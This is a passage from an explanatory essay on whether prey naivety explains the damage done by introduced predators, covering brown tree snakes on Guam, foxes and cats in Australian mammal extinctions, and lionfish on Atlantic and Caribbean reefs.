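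The brown tree snake reached far higher densities on Guam than in its native range. Northern Guam had an estimated 100 or so snakes per hectare around 1985, though Conry cites a much lower estimate of 16 from Savidge. Later counts of 35 to 50 per hectare were still about ten times the density in the native range. On Malaita, in the Solomon Islands, where the snake is native, searchers found snakes at 5% of the rate that the same people did on Guam.

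Conry's data on turtle-doves allow a rough estimate of how much snake numbers mattered. If a good defence had halved the daily risk from snakes, with every other risk unchanged, nesting success in the forest would have risen from 0.3% to only about 5%. If the doves had behaved exactly as they did but met a tenth as many snakes, and so faced a tenth of the risk from them, success would have been about 32%, which is within the normal range for the related mourning dove in North America. A defence that cut the risk tenfold would have worked just as well, but that seems unlikely for a bird that nests on a flimsy platform of twigs. These estimates assume that risk rises in proportion to snake numbers, and they rest on only 12 nests.

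The dove's decline is also hard to explain by naivety alone. The dove comes from the Philippines, where other tree snakes of the genus *Boiga* live, so its ancestors had some history with similar predators. It still declined by 80 to 90% over most of Guam. Two centuries on the island may have weakened its defences, as a much shorter time did in the quolls of Astell Island, but no one has tested this either.

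Snakes became so numerous largely because of lizards. In their native range, young snakes seem to run short of prey small enough to swallow, but oceanic islands have plenty. Fritts and Rodda found that lizards in simple communities on such islands averaged 16.3 kg per hectare, compared with 0.63 kg at 23 tropical mainland sites.

People had also introduced more prey for the snake. A resident released the green anole, a tree lizard, around 1955 to control insects. In 1985 anoles made up 52% of the lizards in the stomachs of snakes from one northern site but only 4.3% of the lizards that herpetologists caught there. The snakes apparently ate so many because anoles sleep at the ends of branches, where the snakes search. The curious skink, which breeds faster than the snake, reached Guam after the war by an unknown route and had become the snake's main food by the 1990s.

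This extra food removed a limit that normally protects prey. When a predator depends on one kind of bird, it goes hungry as the bird becomes rare, and its numbers fall. Guam's snakes could live on skinks and eat the last birds whenever they came across them. Fritts and Rodda estimate that without introduced prey, the snake would have had almost nothing to eat in northern Guam by 1985. Introduced prey explains the loss of birds in the north better than in the south, where birds disappeared before the skink's great increase in the 1970s and 1980s.

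A shortage of enemies is a weaker explanation, although popular accounts often give it. The National Research Council points out that the kinds of animals that eat the snake on Malaita also live on Guam. The snake's abilities helped. It climbs almost anything, and it began hunting on the ground and in the morning when the birds ran out. But at least 20 related species share its main traits.

Naivety probably made the birds easier to catch and so helped the snake multiply in the early years. By the 1980s there were so many snakes that a moderately good defence would not have saved most nests. Researchers could still test whether naivety made the birds easier to catch, because close relatives of Guam's lost birds live on Saipan and Rota.

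### A forest without birds

Birds spread the seeds of an estimated 60 to 70% of the tree species in Guam's native forests. *Brown tree snake could mean Guam will lose more than its birds* (2008) describes how Rogers set 119 seed traps around trees of one species on Guam and Saipan, at distances of up to 20 metres. Nearly every trap on Saipan caught seeds, but on Guam only those directly beneath the trees did. Most of the seeds that had travelled on Saipan had lost their coats, probably in a bird's gut. Future Earth's *Invasive snake has impacts that cascade through forests on Guam* reports that passing through a bird made seeds two to four times more likely to germinate.

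*Effects of an invasive predator cascade to plants via mutualism disruption* combines dispersal and recruitment for two tree species on Guam and three nearby islands, and estimates that the loss of fruit-eating birds may have reduced new seedlings by 61 to 92%. Guam differs from its neighbours in other ways, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but it is hard to think of another difference that would keep every seed under its parent tree. Rogers expects the mixed forest to turn into clumps of single species. The loss of birds may also have affected insects and spiders. Scientific American reports 40 times as many spiders on Guam as on neighbouring islands.

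### Holding the snake back

Trapping protects small areas but removes only a small share of the island's snakes. In 1995 a federal programme caught 6,134 snakes, mostly around ports and airports. At 50 snakes per hectare, that is the number living on 123 hectares, or about 0.2% of the island. Fences are more promising. One masonry design with an electrified ledge withstood more than 1,000 attempts by snakes to cross, and Kennedy mentions a plan to restore 55 hectares of forest behind a snake-proof barrier. The US government also spends several million dollars a year inspecting cargo that leaves Guam, because the snake would threaten similar birds on other islands.

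The snakes remain in 2026, despite decades of attempts to control them. Discover Wildlife's *A handful of snakes conquered this remote Pacific island* describes a new genome study that may help explain how so few founders succeeded. Such a small group should have suffered from inbreeding, but the researchers found nearly 19,000 large-scale differences in the snakes' DNA, concentrated in genes for immunity and smell. They cannot yet tell whether these differences arose before or after the snakes reached Guam.

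Island Conservation (2026) lists two native forest birds as still living on the island. The Guam rail and the Guam kingfisher escaped extinction because biologists took some into captivity in the 1980s, but any that return to unfenced forest will face the same snakes. Savidge and Tom Seibert designed a snake-proof nest box for the starlings, and most nests in it succeed. But a 2019 study they worked on found that few fledglings survive after leaving the nest, mainly because of the snakes.

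## Did foxes and cats wipe out Australian mammals because the mammals were naive?

Australia had about 340 native mammal species when European colonisation began in 1788, and at least 40 of them are now extinct. That is more than a third of the world's mammal extinctions in modern times, according to Woinarski, Legge and colleagues in *Investigating the Causes of an Extinction Catastrophe* (2026). Woinarski, Burbidge and Harrison counted 30 Australian extinctions in *Ongoing unraveling of a continental fauna* (2015). The total has risen partly because taxonomists have since recognised more species among old bones and museum specimens. Continental North America, which Europeans settled earlier, has lost one land mammal, the sea mink, to hunting.

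On other continents, habitat loss and hunting cause most mammal extinctions. In Australia, many of the mammals that died out had been common and lived in deserts and savannas with few people. Around 1900, dealers in Adelaide sold a now-extinct subspecies of brush-tailed bettong, a small relative of the kangaroo, by the dozen for Sunday coursing, in which dogs chase live animals.

### The standard explanation

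Most Australian ecologists blame introduced cats and foxes for the mammal extinctions. Cats arrived in 1788 and now live all over the continent. Foxes followed in the 1870s and now occupy about 70% of it, but not the tropical north or Tasmania.

The extinct species tend to be a suitable size for both foxes and cats to prey on. Wallach and Lundgren (2025), in *Review of evidence that foxes and cats cause extinctions*, challenge the standard explanation for the extinctions. But they call this size pattern the most compelling evidence for that explanation and know of no other way to account for it. Writing for a general audience, they give the vulnerable range as 35 grams to 5.5 kilograms. Some analyses do not find the pattern.

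Several mammals that disappeared from the mainland survive on islands that cats and foxes never reached. The greater stick-nest rat survived on the Franklin Islands, while the lesser stick-nest rat, which had no island population, died out. Woinarski and colleagues list three similar pairs among the bettongs, bandicoots and hare-wallabies. Islands also escaped many other changes that affected the mainland, so these pairs alone do not show that predators were the cause. Events on St Francis Island, off South Australia, were closer to an experiment. A small bettong was abundant there and used to hop into the homestead to eat scraps from the table. It disappeared after people released cats to get rid of it.

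Few ecologists think predators alone caused the losses. Fire and grazing remove the ground cover where small mammals hide, and Woinarski, Burbidge and Harrison named changed fire patterns and predation as the main causes. Introduced rabbits strip vegetation and feed cats and foxes, much as introduced skinks fed Guam's snakes. When a virus killed large numbers of rabbits in 1995, cats and foxes declined too, and some threatened desert mammals then spread and multiplied. The mammals may have benefited from the extra vegetation as well as from having fewer predators.

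### The challenge and the reply

Wallach and Lundgren argued in *BioScience* that conservationists had accepted the case against foxes and cats on little evidence. All seven earlier reviews they found relied on expert opinion about what had harmed each species. Wallach and Lundgren's claim was that nobody had shown how much harm the predators did, not that the predators were harmless.

Woinarski and 25 co-authors replied in the same journal in January 2026. The Biodiversity Council's media release *Cats and foxes did it* (2026) includes a quote calling the original argument "denialist" and unfit for a scientific journal. The papers disagree less than this suggests, especially on the timing of the losses.

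### Did the predators arrive first?

Wallach and Lundgren checked whether foxes and cats arrived early enough to have caused the losses blamed on them. They compared the last confirmed records of 164 vanished populations, from 52 species, with maps of the predators' spread. Of the losses blamed on foxes, 35% had a last record earlier than any estimate of the foxes' arrival, and another 8% had dates too vague to show which came first. For cats, the figures were 1% and 18%.

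Woinarski and colleagues object that a species can survive long after its last record. Few naturalists visited the deserts, so animals there could go unrecorded for decades. Cats and foxes could also have been present before anyone recorded them. Aboriginal people who lived in these areas often remembered animals persisting long after the last museum record, but only nine of the 178 dates in Wallach and Lundgren's dataset came from such accounts. Another 53 concerned one species, the greater bilby, which can live alongside cats where cats are scarce.

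The reply also reanalysed the dates with a statistical model that allows for vague records. It estimated that a species' last record came, on average, 41 years after cats arrived and 4 years after foxes arrived. The 95% interval for foxes runs from about 2.5 years before they arrived to 11 years after, so these records cannot show whether the foxes or the losses came first. For cats, the reply found only two populations with a last record before the cats arrived. Both records were undated bones that Wallach and Lundgren had assigned to 1788 and 1789. Wallach and Lundgren's figure of 1% also amounts to about two populations, so the two sides hardly disagree about the order of events for cats.

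This order of events is only weak evidence that cats caused the losses. Cats spread early, so almost any loss would have followed their arrival, and colonists brought livestock and new ways of burning the land in the same period. The 41-year gap also suggests that many populations did not collapse as soon as cats arrived.

Local accounts make a stronger case against foxes. The museum collector Charles Hoy wrote in 1919 that the Tamworth district of New South Wales had been overrun with wallabies until three years earlier, but that they disappeared soon after foxes came. Woinarski and colleagues also cite a study finding that bettongs vanished from each district of New South Wales within five years of the fox's arrival. A general cause such as drought would be unlikely to match the fox's spread from district to district.

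### What happens when people remove the predators?

Wallach and Lundgren next looked for every study that linked foxes or cats to a threatened mammal, and found 331. Many showed only that the predators eat the mammal. Others recorded the mammal's numbers after poison baiting but not the numbers of foxes or cats, so they could not show whether the bait had worked. For 76% of the species said to be threatened by foxes and 80% of those said to be threatened by cats, no study with data on both predator and prey numbers supported the claim. About half of the studies with such data did not support it. For example, the Australian government rates both predators as a very high threat to the mountain pygmy possum, but the only evidence Wallach and Lundgren found was possum remains in droppings.

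The best evidence was for the brush-tailed rabbit-rat. All six population studies of this species implicated cats, although the studies shared some authors, sites and data.

The reply's main objection is that control programmes often fail to reduce cat numbers. If native mammals don't recover while cat numbers stay the same, that is not evidence that cats are harmless to them. This objection is right, and it resembles Wallach and Lundgren's own complaint about the baiting studies. A baiting programme tests the explanation only if someone also counts the predators.

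Excluding cats and foxes completely is a cleaner test. Australia now has 140 havens, which are islands or fenced areas without either predator, and conservationists have moved threatened mammals into many of them. The mammals usually thrive inside havens but fail outside them unless people keep the predators' numbers very low. The burrowing bettong once occupied more than a million square kilometres of the mainland, but reintroductions there have succeeded only where people have removed foxes and either removed or heavily suppressed cats.

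Wallach and Lundgren anticipate this argument, replying that havens differ from their surroundings in other ways and that animals released by people may fare worse than wild-born ones. Some fences do keep out rabbits as well as predators. But poor survival after release cannot explain the whole contrast, because conservationists also release animals inside the fences, where they do well. Wallach and Lundgren accept that predators seem to explain the plains rat's distribution at one South Australian reserve. The rats can pass through the fence, yet they are common inside and abruptly become rare outside.

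They also doubt that foxes and cats would hunt a species to extinction, since predators that eat many kinds of prey usually switch away from a rare one. But foxes that broke into fenced reserves killed 36 to 77% of the bettongs, even where rabbits were 700 times more abundant. The fences may have made the bettongs easier to catch by keeping them in, but the foxes clearly killed bettongs even when they were not common.

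### Are there fewer mammals where there are more predators?

For their last test, Wallach and Lundgren did a meta-analysis, which statistically pools many studies by putting their results on one scale, called an effect size. They used 45 datasets on 14 threatened species. The effect size was the correlation between predator and mammal numbers, which runs from −1 (mammals are always scarcer when predators are more numerous) to +1 (the two rise and fall together). The results, converted back to correlations from the scale used in the analysis, were roughly as follows.

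| Comparison | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Foxes, all data | −0.4 | −0.6 to −0.1 |
| Foxes, between places | −0.5 | −0.7 to −0.2 |
| Foxes, over time | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.5 |
| Cats, all data | +0.2 | −0.1 to +0.5 |

Wallach and Lundgren say that the lack of a clear fox correlation over time weakens the case. But the interval for the correlation over time is wide enough to include the correlation between places, so the data are too few to show that the two differ. The sample also contained mostly the larger threatened species, and they acknowledge that this could hide harm by cats to smaller ones.

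According to the reply, a harmful predator need not produce a negative correlation. Rain in the desert increases the numbers of native mammals, cats and foxes together, and drought reduces them all. Cats may be scarce because they have already eaten most of the prey. The most vulnerable species may be missing from the data because they are extinct. These are good reasons to put little weight on the cat result. They also mean that a correlation between wild populations can rarely count against the standard explanation, so its supporters need experiments that change the number of predators.

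### Facts and standards of proof

Some of this dispute is about facts. More Aboriginal testimony and better dates for old bones could show which species were still alive after foxes arrived. Researchers also disagree about whether anyone has run a full experiment, with counts before and after a change and similar sites left unchanged. Wallach and Lundgren found none among their population studies, while Woinarski and colleagues say that some reintroductions qualify.

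Most of the remaining disagreement is about how much evidence is needed to blame a predator for the loss of each species. Wallach and Lundgren want population data for every species. Woinarski and colleagues accept an inference from body size, islands, eyewitness accounts and havens combined. No one can meet the stricter standard for some extinct species. For example, scientists know the desert bettong from a single specimen, collected in 1933.

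Foxes and cats were probably a major cause of the losses as a whole. Havens show how much harm these predators can do, and the other evidence supports the same conclusion. Confidence about any one species should often be much lower. The reply attributes nine of the 40 extinctions to causes other than cats and foxes, and it does not supply the missing population studies for most of the living species on Wallach and Lundgren's list. It also overstates Wallach and Lundgren's position in places. Its summary table attributes to them the claim that extinctions "mostly" preceded the predators, whereas they reported that 31% of the records failed to confirm the expected order.

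An experiment could settle much of the argument for living species. Researchers would remove cats from some randomly chosen areas, foxes from others and both from a third group, while leaving fire, livestock and rabbits alone. They would count predators and prey before and after the removals, both in these areas and in areas where they removed nothing. Researchers cannot test extinct species this way, but knowing how their surviving relatives respond would help.

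### Predators do not need naive prey

Even if foxes and cats caused most of the extinctions, the mammals need not have been naive. Suppose a population of 1,000 bettongs would grow by 200 a year without cats. If cats kill 250 a year, the population shrinks, whether or not the bettongs recognise them as predators. Slow breeding, sparse cover and abundant rabbits for the cats to eat can all cause such a decline.

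The two sides often fail to separate these questions. In the Biodiversity Council's release, the ecologist Katherine Moseby calls many native animals "quite defenceless" because they did not evolve with such predators, but she adds that most breed too slowly to replace their losses. Wallach and Lundgren treat the lack of evidence for naivety as a weakness in the case against the predators. They cite pooled analyses in which prey were about as wary of introduced predators as of native ones. They also cite a comparison in which small mammals responded to fox scent in much the same way in Australia as in Israel and the United States, where foxes are native.

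This evidence bears on why foxes and cats were so destructive, but it cannot rule them out as the cause of the extinctions, since wary animals also get eaten. Alexandra Carthey, an ecologist who studies naivety, co-authored both the 2026 reply and *Savviness of prey to introduced predators*, the 2022 paper that cast doubt on whether naivety usually lasts. The two positions are compatible. The survivors' behaviour is also an uncertain guide to how their ancestors or the extinct species behaved, because the most naive animals may have died first.

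### Bandicoots in the backyard

The best-known evidence that some Australian mammals remain naive comes from two surveys of suburban gardens. Carthey and Banks (2012), in *When Does an Alien Become a Native Species?*, asked Sydney residents living beside national parks about the cone-shaped holes that bandicoots leave when digging for food. Of the 197 suitable backyards, 97 had no pets, 52 had dogs, 36 had cats and 12 had both. Holes were less common in yards with dogs than in yards without pets, but yards with cats did not differ from those without pets. Most owners usually kept their pets indoors at night, when bandicoots feed, so the dogs were probably not just chasing the bandicoots away.

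Carthey and Banks attribute the difference to dingoes, which are close relatives of domestic dogs and reached mainland Australia about 4,000 years ago. If bandicoots learned or evolved to avoid dingoes, they might avoid dogs too. Cats have been there for only about 200 years, which may be too short a time for bandicoots to do the same.

Dingoes never reached Tasmania, and European settlers brought both dogs and cats there. If experience with dingoes explains the Sydney result, Tasmanian bandicoots should avoid neither pet. *Does Historical Coexistence with Dingoes Explain Current Avoidance of Domestic Dogs?* reports that a survey of 548 Hobart residents found no avoidance of either. The result also counts against the idea that long experience with native marsupial predators prepared bandicoots for dogs, since Tasmania has such predators too.

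The contrast between the cities is uncertain because the surveys measured bandicoot activity differently. The Hobart survey used reports of sightings and droppings rather than holes, because other local animals dig similar holes. Sightings were the only measure used in both surveys, and in both cities they were no rarer in yards with dogs. Sightings may be a poor measure of how often a nocturnal animal visits, but nobody knows whether counting holes in Hobart would have shown the same avoidance as in Sydney. The surveys also covered different mixes of bandicoot species, and residents chose whether to take part.

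Even if the contrast is real, it does not show how long bandicoots need to lose their naivety. Mainland bandicoots might have learned to avoid dingoes within a few generations or only after thousands of years. No one recorded how they behaved when the first dingoes arrived.

### Naive, or making a sensible choice?

Animals may also ignore a predator because avoiding it is not worth the effort. Carthey and Banks point out that cats roam beyond their owners' yards, while dogs tend to stay put. A bandicoot can escape a dog by feeding next door, but that protects it much less from a cat. Bandicoots that avoid dogs' yards but not cats' yards may therefore recognize both as dangerous.

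This reading explains the Sydney result without appealing to dingoes, but it explains the Hobart result less well. Dogs in Hobart are dangerous to bandicoots, since 14 of roughly 200 dog owners reported that their dogs had killed one. Food or shelter might make the risk worthwhile, but the Hobart researchers could see no reason why this would be true there and not in Sydney. Such a difference is possible, but neither survey measured how much food the yards offered or how hungry the bandicoots were.

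A more direct test used live cats. In *Variable Vigilance*, Edwards, Dennien and colleagues (2025) drew on a trial of confined female cats as lures for feral ones on three properties in south-east Queensland. On each property, cameras recorded wildlife around an empty enclosure for at least five days, and then for 11 to 15 days with a cat inside. A second enclosure contained the cat's urine and droppings, and a speaker that played its calls at night.

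Visits by red-necked wallabies fell by about half when the cat arrived. Kangaroos, magpies, noisy miners and northern brown bandicoots showed no clear change, though the bandicoot results were imprecise and are compatible with anything from a fall of about a third to a rise of nearly 40%. At the enclosures with only smells and calls, wallabies and grey butcherbirds visited less often, while magpies visited more often, perhaps to investigate or mob the supposed cat.

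Edwards and colleagues suggest that the species that did not change their visits may fail to recognise cats as a threat. But a cat in a metal enclosure poses little danger, so a bandicoot could recognise it and still feed nearby. An adult kangaroo has little to fear from any cat. The wallabies may have avoided an unfamiliar smell or noise rather than a cat in particular. The trial did not include a harmless but equally unfamiliar animal, which would have helped distinguish these explanations, or a dog, which would have allowed comparison with the Sydney survey.

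Researchers could test whether bandicoots recognise predators separately from how dangerous they judge them to be. They would give captive-born bandicoots from Tasmania and the mainland equal food and shelter, then present both groups with the same cues from dogs, cats and harmless animals. Experiments that expose bettongs and bilbies to cats inside fenced reserves test whether such animals can become warier.

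Where bandicoots survive may depend on much besides their ability to recognise predators. In Hobart, residents were most likely to report them in yards with plenty of shelter close to bushland. Wallach and Lundgren point out that the eastern barred bandicoot, one of the species found there, shared its mainland range with cats for over a century and a half before it disappeared from the wild. It survives in Tasmania in reduced numbers, and conservationists have established it on Phillip Island, off Victoria, after removing the foxes. Tasmania has cats and dogs but no established foxes, and the absence of foxes may have done more to save its bandicoots than any wariness.

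## Do Atlantic and Caribbean reef fish recognise lionfish as predators?

Marine biologists were already working on Bahamian reefs when lionfish arrived, whereas few people recorded how Australian mammals behaved when they first met foxes. The red lionfish, *Pterois volitans*, is a striped Indo-Pacific fish with venomous spines. Aquarium owners probably released it off Florida in the 1980s or early 1990s. In *Invasive Indo-Pacific lionfish Pterois volitans reduce recruitment of Atlantic coral-reef fishes*, Albins and Hixon (2008) report finding their first lionfish near Lee Stocking Island, in the Bahamas, in the summer of 2005, and seeing more than 100 in the same area two summers later.

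### How a lionfish hunts

A hunting lionfish swims slowly towards its prey with its large pectoral fins spread, often corners it against a rock, and then sucks it in by suddenly opening its mouth. *Biology and ecology of the lionfish Pterois volitans/Pterois miles* calls this strategy practically unique among the predatory fishes of the western Atlantic. Many lionfish also blow jets of water at the fish they stalk, which no other predator is known to do to prey that could swim away.

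Bottacini, Ridder and colleagues (2026), in *Lionfish (Pterois miles) blow directed jets of water to manipulate prey behavior*, filmed a closely related species of lionfish hunting young seabass and seabream. Fish tend to turn into a current, so prey hit by a jet turned to face the lionfish. The jets raised the odds of a head-first catch about 12-fold with seabass and 8-fold with seabream. Fish are easier to swallow head-first because their spines fold back. But strikes succeeded no more often with jets than without, and the lionfish caught every seabream they struck at either way. The jets seem to help with swallowing, but they don't explain why prey let the lionfish get so close.

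Camouflage might keep prey from recognising lionfish. *Worst case scenario* (Albins and Hixon, 2011) lists cryptic shape, colour and behaviour among the lionfish's advantages, but Bottacini and colleagues think the fish is too large and conspicuous to hide. Both could be right if prey see the lionfish but don't recognise it as a predator.

Atlantic fish have had little chance to learn what a lionfish looks like. Anton, Cure and colleagues (2016) point out in *Prey naiveté to invasive lionfish Pterois volitans on Caribbean coral reefs* that the Isthmus of Panama has separated Atlantic and Pacific marine species for more than three million years. The Caribbean has five native species from the lionfish's family, the scorpionfishes, but they are rare and lack its stripes, feathery fins and habit of hovering. The lionfish may therefore not match any predator archetype that Atlantic prey know,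 although Cox and Lima expected marine prey to be naive only rarely. Prey might still recognise a lionfish by smell if it smells like the native scorpionfishes, but fish that know one predator's smell may generalise only to species in the same genus.

### Losses on the reefs

Albins and Hixon measured the damage on 20 small reefs, each one or three square metres in area and 200 metres apart. They paired the reefs by location and resident fish, and moved one lionfish onto one reef of each pair. Divers then counted the small fish for five weeks in the summer of 2007, when larvae settle on the reefs. The reefs without lionfish gained about 35 young fish each, and those with a lionfish gained 28 fewer, a reduction of 79%. The 95% interval was 2 to 54 fewer fish, so the true loss could have been anywhere from slight to total. Predation was almost certainly the cause, since nine of the ten lionfish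 had fish in their stomachs. Albins and Hixon also watched one large lionfish eat more than 20 small wrasses in half an hour.

This experiment shows what an extra predator eats, but it had no reefs with an added native predator for comparison. *Effects of invasive Pacific red lionfish Pterois volitans versus a native predator* (Albins 2012) made that comparison, and Anton and colleagues cite it as evidence that lionfish obtain food faster than native predators do. Either naive prey or more skilful hunting by lionfish would explain the difference.

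Losses were also large on natural reefs. Green, Akins and colleagues (2012), in *Invasive Lionfish Drive Atlantic Coral Reef Fish Declines*, surveyed nine reefs off New Providence, another Bahamian island. By 2010 lionfish made up nearly 40% of the predators there by weight, and the combined weight of the 42 species they ate had fallen by 65% in two years. The surveys can show only that the two changes coincided, but the patch-reef experiment makes it more likely that lionfish caused much of the decline.

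Hackerott and colleagues (2017) found no apparent effect of lionfish on prey along the continuous barrier reef of Belize. They argued that earlier experiments had exaggerated the harm by using unnaturally high densities of lionfish. In a preprint written in reply, Ingeman et al. (2017) dispute this and warn that managers may wrongly conclude that lionfish need no control. The density in the original experiment, one lionfish on a reef the size of a double bed, seems high but not unnatural, since 24 young lionfish settled unaided on 48 such reefs within 70 days that summer. A stronger objection to the experiments is that a small, isolated reef may not behave like a continuous one. BCO-DMO, a US repository of ocean research data, summarises later field experiments on reefs of various sizes, in which lionfish caused severe declines in many species and eliminated some locally. The harm is well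 established for the Bahamas, but it may be smaller on reefs like those in Belize.

### How close will prey come?

Anton and colleagues tested recognition by measuring how close small fish came to a larger one. They put three young white grunts on one side of a mesh in an underwater cage and a larger fish on the other. The grunts could see and smell the larger fish, but it could not eat them. The researchers filmed for two minutes and measured the shortest distance between any grunt and the larger fish's mouth. The grunts came from a Bahamian population that had lived with lionfish for about four years.

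Over seven trials with each species, the grunts came on average 42% closer to a lionfish than to a Nassau grouper, a native predator. They came about as close to the lionfish as to a harmless wrasse. In a second experiment with four native predators, the grunts again came closer to the lionfish than to three of them, by 35 to 49%. The difference for the fourth, the yellowtail snapper, was 27% and may have been due to chance.

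Results for free-swimming fish were more mixed. Divers found that five prey species kept 25 to 30% farther from two native groupers than from lionfish, but came 39% closer to the harmless wrasse than to lionfish. Anton and colleagues suspect that the wrasse result is a measurement problem, because the wrasse moves around more and its distance from other fish is hard to judge. They may be right, but a simpler explanation is that the prey were somewhat wary of lionfish, though less so than of groupers.

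Distance is also an imperfect measure of fear. A small fish that stays 15 cm from a lionfish and 25 cm from a grouper may be judging both correctly if the grouper strikes from farther away. Anton and colleagues did not know the lionfish's striking distance. Bottacini and colleagues have since measured an average of 8.2 cm for lionfish that used jets on seabream. Many of the prey that came closer to lionfish than to groupers may therefore still have been out of reach, but Anton and colleagues recorded three approaches that were clearly within reach, less than 5 cm from a lionfish's mouth.

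The researchers also compared related prey species in the Bahamas and Guam, where lionfish are native. In cages, the Bahamian fish came 35% closer to lionfish than the Guam fish did, and among free-swimming fish the difference was 27%. This is what we would expect if the Bahamian fish were naive. But the researchers did not test any other predator in Guam, so the fish there may keep farther away from everything.

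### Other fish, other cues

Anton and colleagues summarise three earlier studies with conflicting results. Kindinger (2015) found that threespot damselfish reacted to a lionfish no differently than to a harmless control. Black and colleagues (2014) found that another damselfish, the beaugregory, came closer to lionfish than to a native lizardfish, but only when males were with females. Marsh-Hunkin and colleagues (2013) found that two species of goby responded to lionfish much as they did to Nassau grouper on more than half of the measures, though some of their responses to lionfish were no stronger than those to a harmless control. Gobies may recognise lionfish better than damselfish do, or the measures may differ in sensitivity.

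*Homing decisions reveal lack of risk perception by Caribbean damselfish of invasive lionfish* criticises most of this work for constraining the fish in tanks, bottles and cages. In its own experiment, displaced bicolor damselfish returned to their territories past a model lionfish or a model of a native predator. They showed no sign of seeing the lionfish as a risk. Unlike the caged grunts, they could judge the lionfish only by its appearance, so the result doesn't show whether they would recognise one by its smell or movement.

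### Ten years later

By 2015 lionfish had been hunting around Eleuthera, in the Bahamas, for about a decade. Berchtold and Côté (2020), in *Effect of early exposure to predation on risk perception and survival*, tested whether young striped parrotfish there had begun to recognise them as predators. They took parrotfish from two reefs with many predators and two with few, put them in tanks, and showed them a lionfish, a native grouper or an empty compartment. In separate trials they added water carrying each predator's smell, and in others they combined sight and smell.

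Scientific American's *Shyness Helps Parrotfish Survive Invasive Predators* reports that most of the parrotfish froze, hid or swam less when they saw or smelled the grouper. Their responses to the lionfish and to plain seawater did not clearly differ. This is good evidence of level 1 naivety, because the same fish in the same tanks did react to the grouper, a predator they knew.

The researchers then put each parrotfish in a tank with a hungry lionfish for up to two hours, and 57% were eaten. The best predictor of survival was how long a fish had hidden in the earlier tests, regardless of what it had been shown. The fish that hid longest came mainly from reefs with many predators, and they hid even when shown an empty tank. In signal detection terms, they had a low threshold for fleeing from anything, which protected them from a predator they did not recognise.

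Aaron Wirsing, a biologist who was not involved in the study, suggests that lionfish may be making prey populations more cautious by eating the bolder fish. The result fits this, but the high-predation reefs also had native predators, which could have eaten bold fish or frightened the survivors. The difference between reefs also does not show that shyness is evolving, because most reef fish drift as larvae before they settle, so neighbouring reefs probably receive young from the same parents. In 2016, Anton and colleagues proposed repeating their trials on the same species, which would test more directly for change over time.

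### Does the lionfish hide its scent?

Parrotfish might fail to recognise lionfish after ten years because lionfish are unusually hard to recognise, even for fish that evolved with them. Lönnstedt and McCormick (2013) made this claim in *Ultimate Predators* after experiments at Lizard Island, on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. If they are right, experience may not help Atlantic prey much, and naivety is a poor explanation for the prey's failure to recognise lionfish.

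Lönnstedt and McCormick used a Pacific damselfish, the blue-green chromis, as prey. Injured damselfish release a chemical that alarms others of their species, and a fish that detects this chemical together with a new smell or sight usually learns to fear the new cue. The researchers used this method to try to train young chromis to fear a rockcod, a zebra lionfish or a red lionfish. The trained fish fed less and hid when they saw or smelled the rockcod. They reacted to the zebra lionfish's smell but not its appearance, and to neither cue from the red lionfish.

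Training also failed to protect chromis from red lionfish. Rockcod ate 94% of untrained chromis within 48 hours but only 33% of trained ones, whereas red lionfish ate every chromis within 24 hours, trained or not. Lönnstedt and McCormick proposed that the red lionfish gives off a scent that marks it as harmless, but they analysed no chemicals, so this is a guess.

The data are in serious doubt. The Scientist reported that in 2017 *Science* retracted a different paper by Lönnstedt and a colleague at Uppsala University after a Swedish review board found "scientific dishonesty". The two disagreed with parts of the board's report but asked for the retraction. According to Times Higher Education's *Fishy research opens a can of worms*, Uppsala later found both guilty of research misconduct.

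James Cook University, where Lönnstedt had done the lionfish work for her doctorate, then commissioned an outside inquiry. In *Report of the Independent External Research Misconduct Inquiry*, Rix, Gillanders and colleagues (2020) found no misconduct in her research there, but they could not establish how many lionfish the 2013 experiments had used. Using each fish only once would have required about 200 red lionfish, but the data file listed 32 and the research station's informal records listed about 13. Lönnstedt told the panel that many researchers had shared or borrowed fish. The panel thought the team had probably reused lionfish without reporting it, and judged the work inadequately documented. The paper has not been retracted and carries no notice of concern.

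Reusing the same lionfish across trials matters because individuals hunt differently. Bottacini and colleagues filmed three lionfish of the same length; one blew jets of water at every prey, one at none and one only sometimes. If a dozen animals supplied most of the 2013 trials, the results may reflect the behaviour of those individuals more than that of the species.

McCormick and Allan (2016), in *Lionfish misidentification circumvents an optimized escape response by prey*, reported similar results with the whitetail damselfish. They trained the fish in much the same way, then showed them a predator or added its smell, and startled them by dropping a weight into the water. Fish exposed to a rockcod reacted sooner and fled faster, but those exposed to a red lionfish did no better than those shown a harmless butterflyfish. This supports the earlier claim, but the two studies share an author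 and a research station, and this one used only three lionfish for the visual tests.

Anton and colleagues' observations in Guam are evidence against the claim that prey cannot detect lionfish. Free-swimming prey there, including the blue-green chromis, stayed at least 25 cm from lionfish, although without a comparison predator this doesn't prove that they recognised them. The claim of a hidden scent needs an independent repetition, preferably one that presents a lionfish, a familiar predator and a harmless fish to related prey in both oceans. The Atlantic tests do not depend on whether that claim is correct.

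### Are the big predators naive too?

Large groupers and sharks could also be naive in failing to recognise lionfish as food. Albins and Hixon cite early evidence that Bahamian groupers sometimes eat lionfish, but fishing has removed many of the groupers large enough to do so. Researchers disagree about how the remaining groupers affect lionfish. Anton and colleagues side with a 2013 study which found that native predators do not seem to control lionfish, but note that a 2011 study reached the opposite conclusion.

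A grouper may leave lionfish alone out of caution rather than ignorance, because their spines carry venom that may kill a fish. Lionfish have few recorded predators even in their native range, where large fish have had plenty of time to learn that lionfish are edible. Researchers could test the two explanations by offering groupers from the native and invaded ranges lionfish with and without spines, alongside familiar prey.

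### The invasion in 2026

Lionfish now occupy the whole Caribbean and the Gulf of Mexico and are still spreading along the coast of Brazil, according to Wageningen University's *learning from the best*. By 2020, however, biologists had seen declines in the northern Caribbean. Côté speculated that shyer prey might be one reason, but nobody has shown this.

A second invasion, by *Pterois miles*, began in the Mediterranean around 2012. This is the species Bottacini and colleagues filmed, and it probably came through the Suez Canal. Discover Wildlife's *Venomous lionfish are invading the Mediterranean Sea* reports that it has reached waters scientists had thought too cold for it. Bottacini and colleagues describe Mediterranean prey as naive and cite an average closest approach of about 25 cm. That figure is hard to interpret alone, because the closest any free-swimming prey came to a lionfish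 in Guam was also about 25 cm. As in the Bahamas, it is more useful to compare it with how close the same fish will come to a predator they know.

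## Are introduced predators more harmful than native ones, and does naivety explain it?

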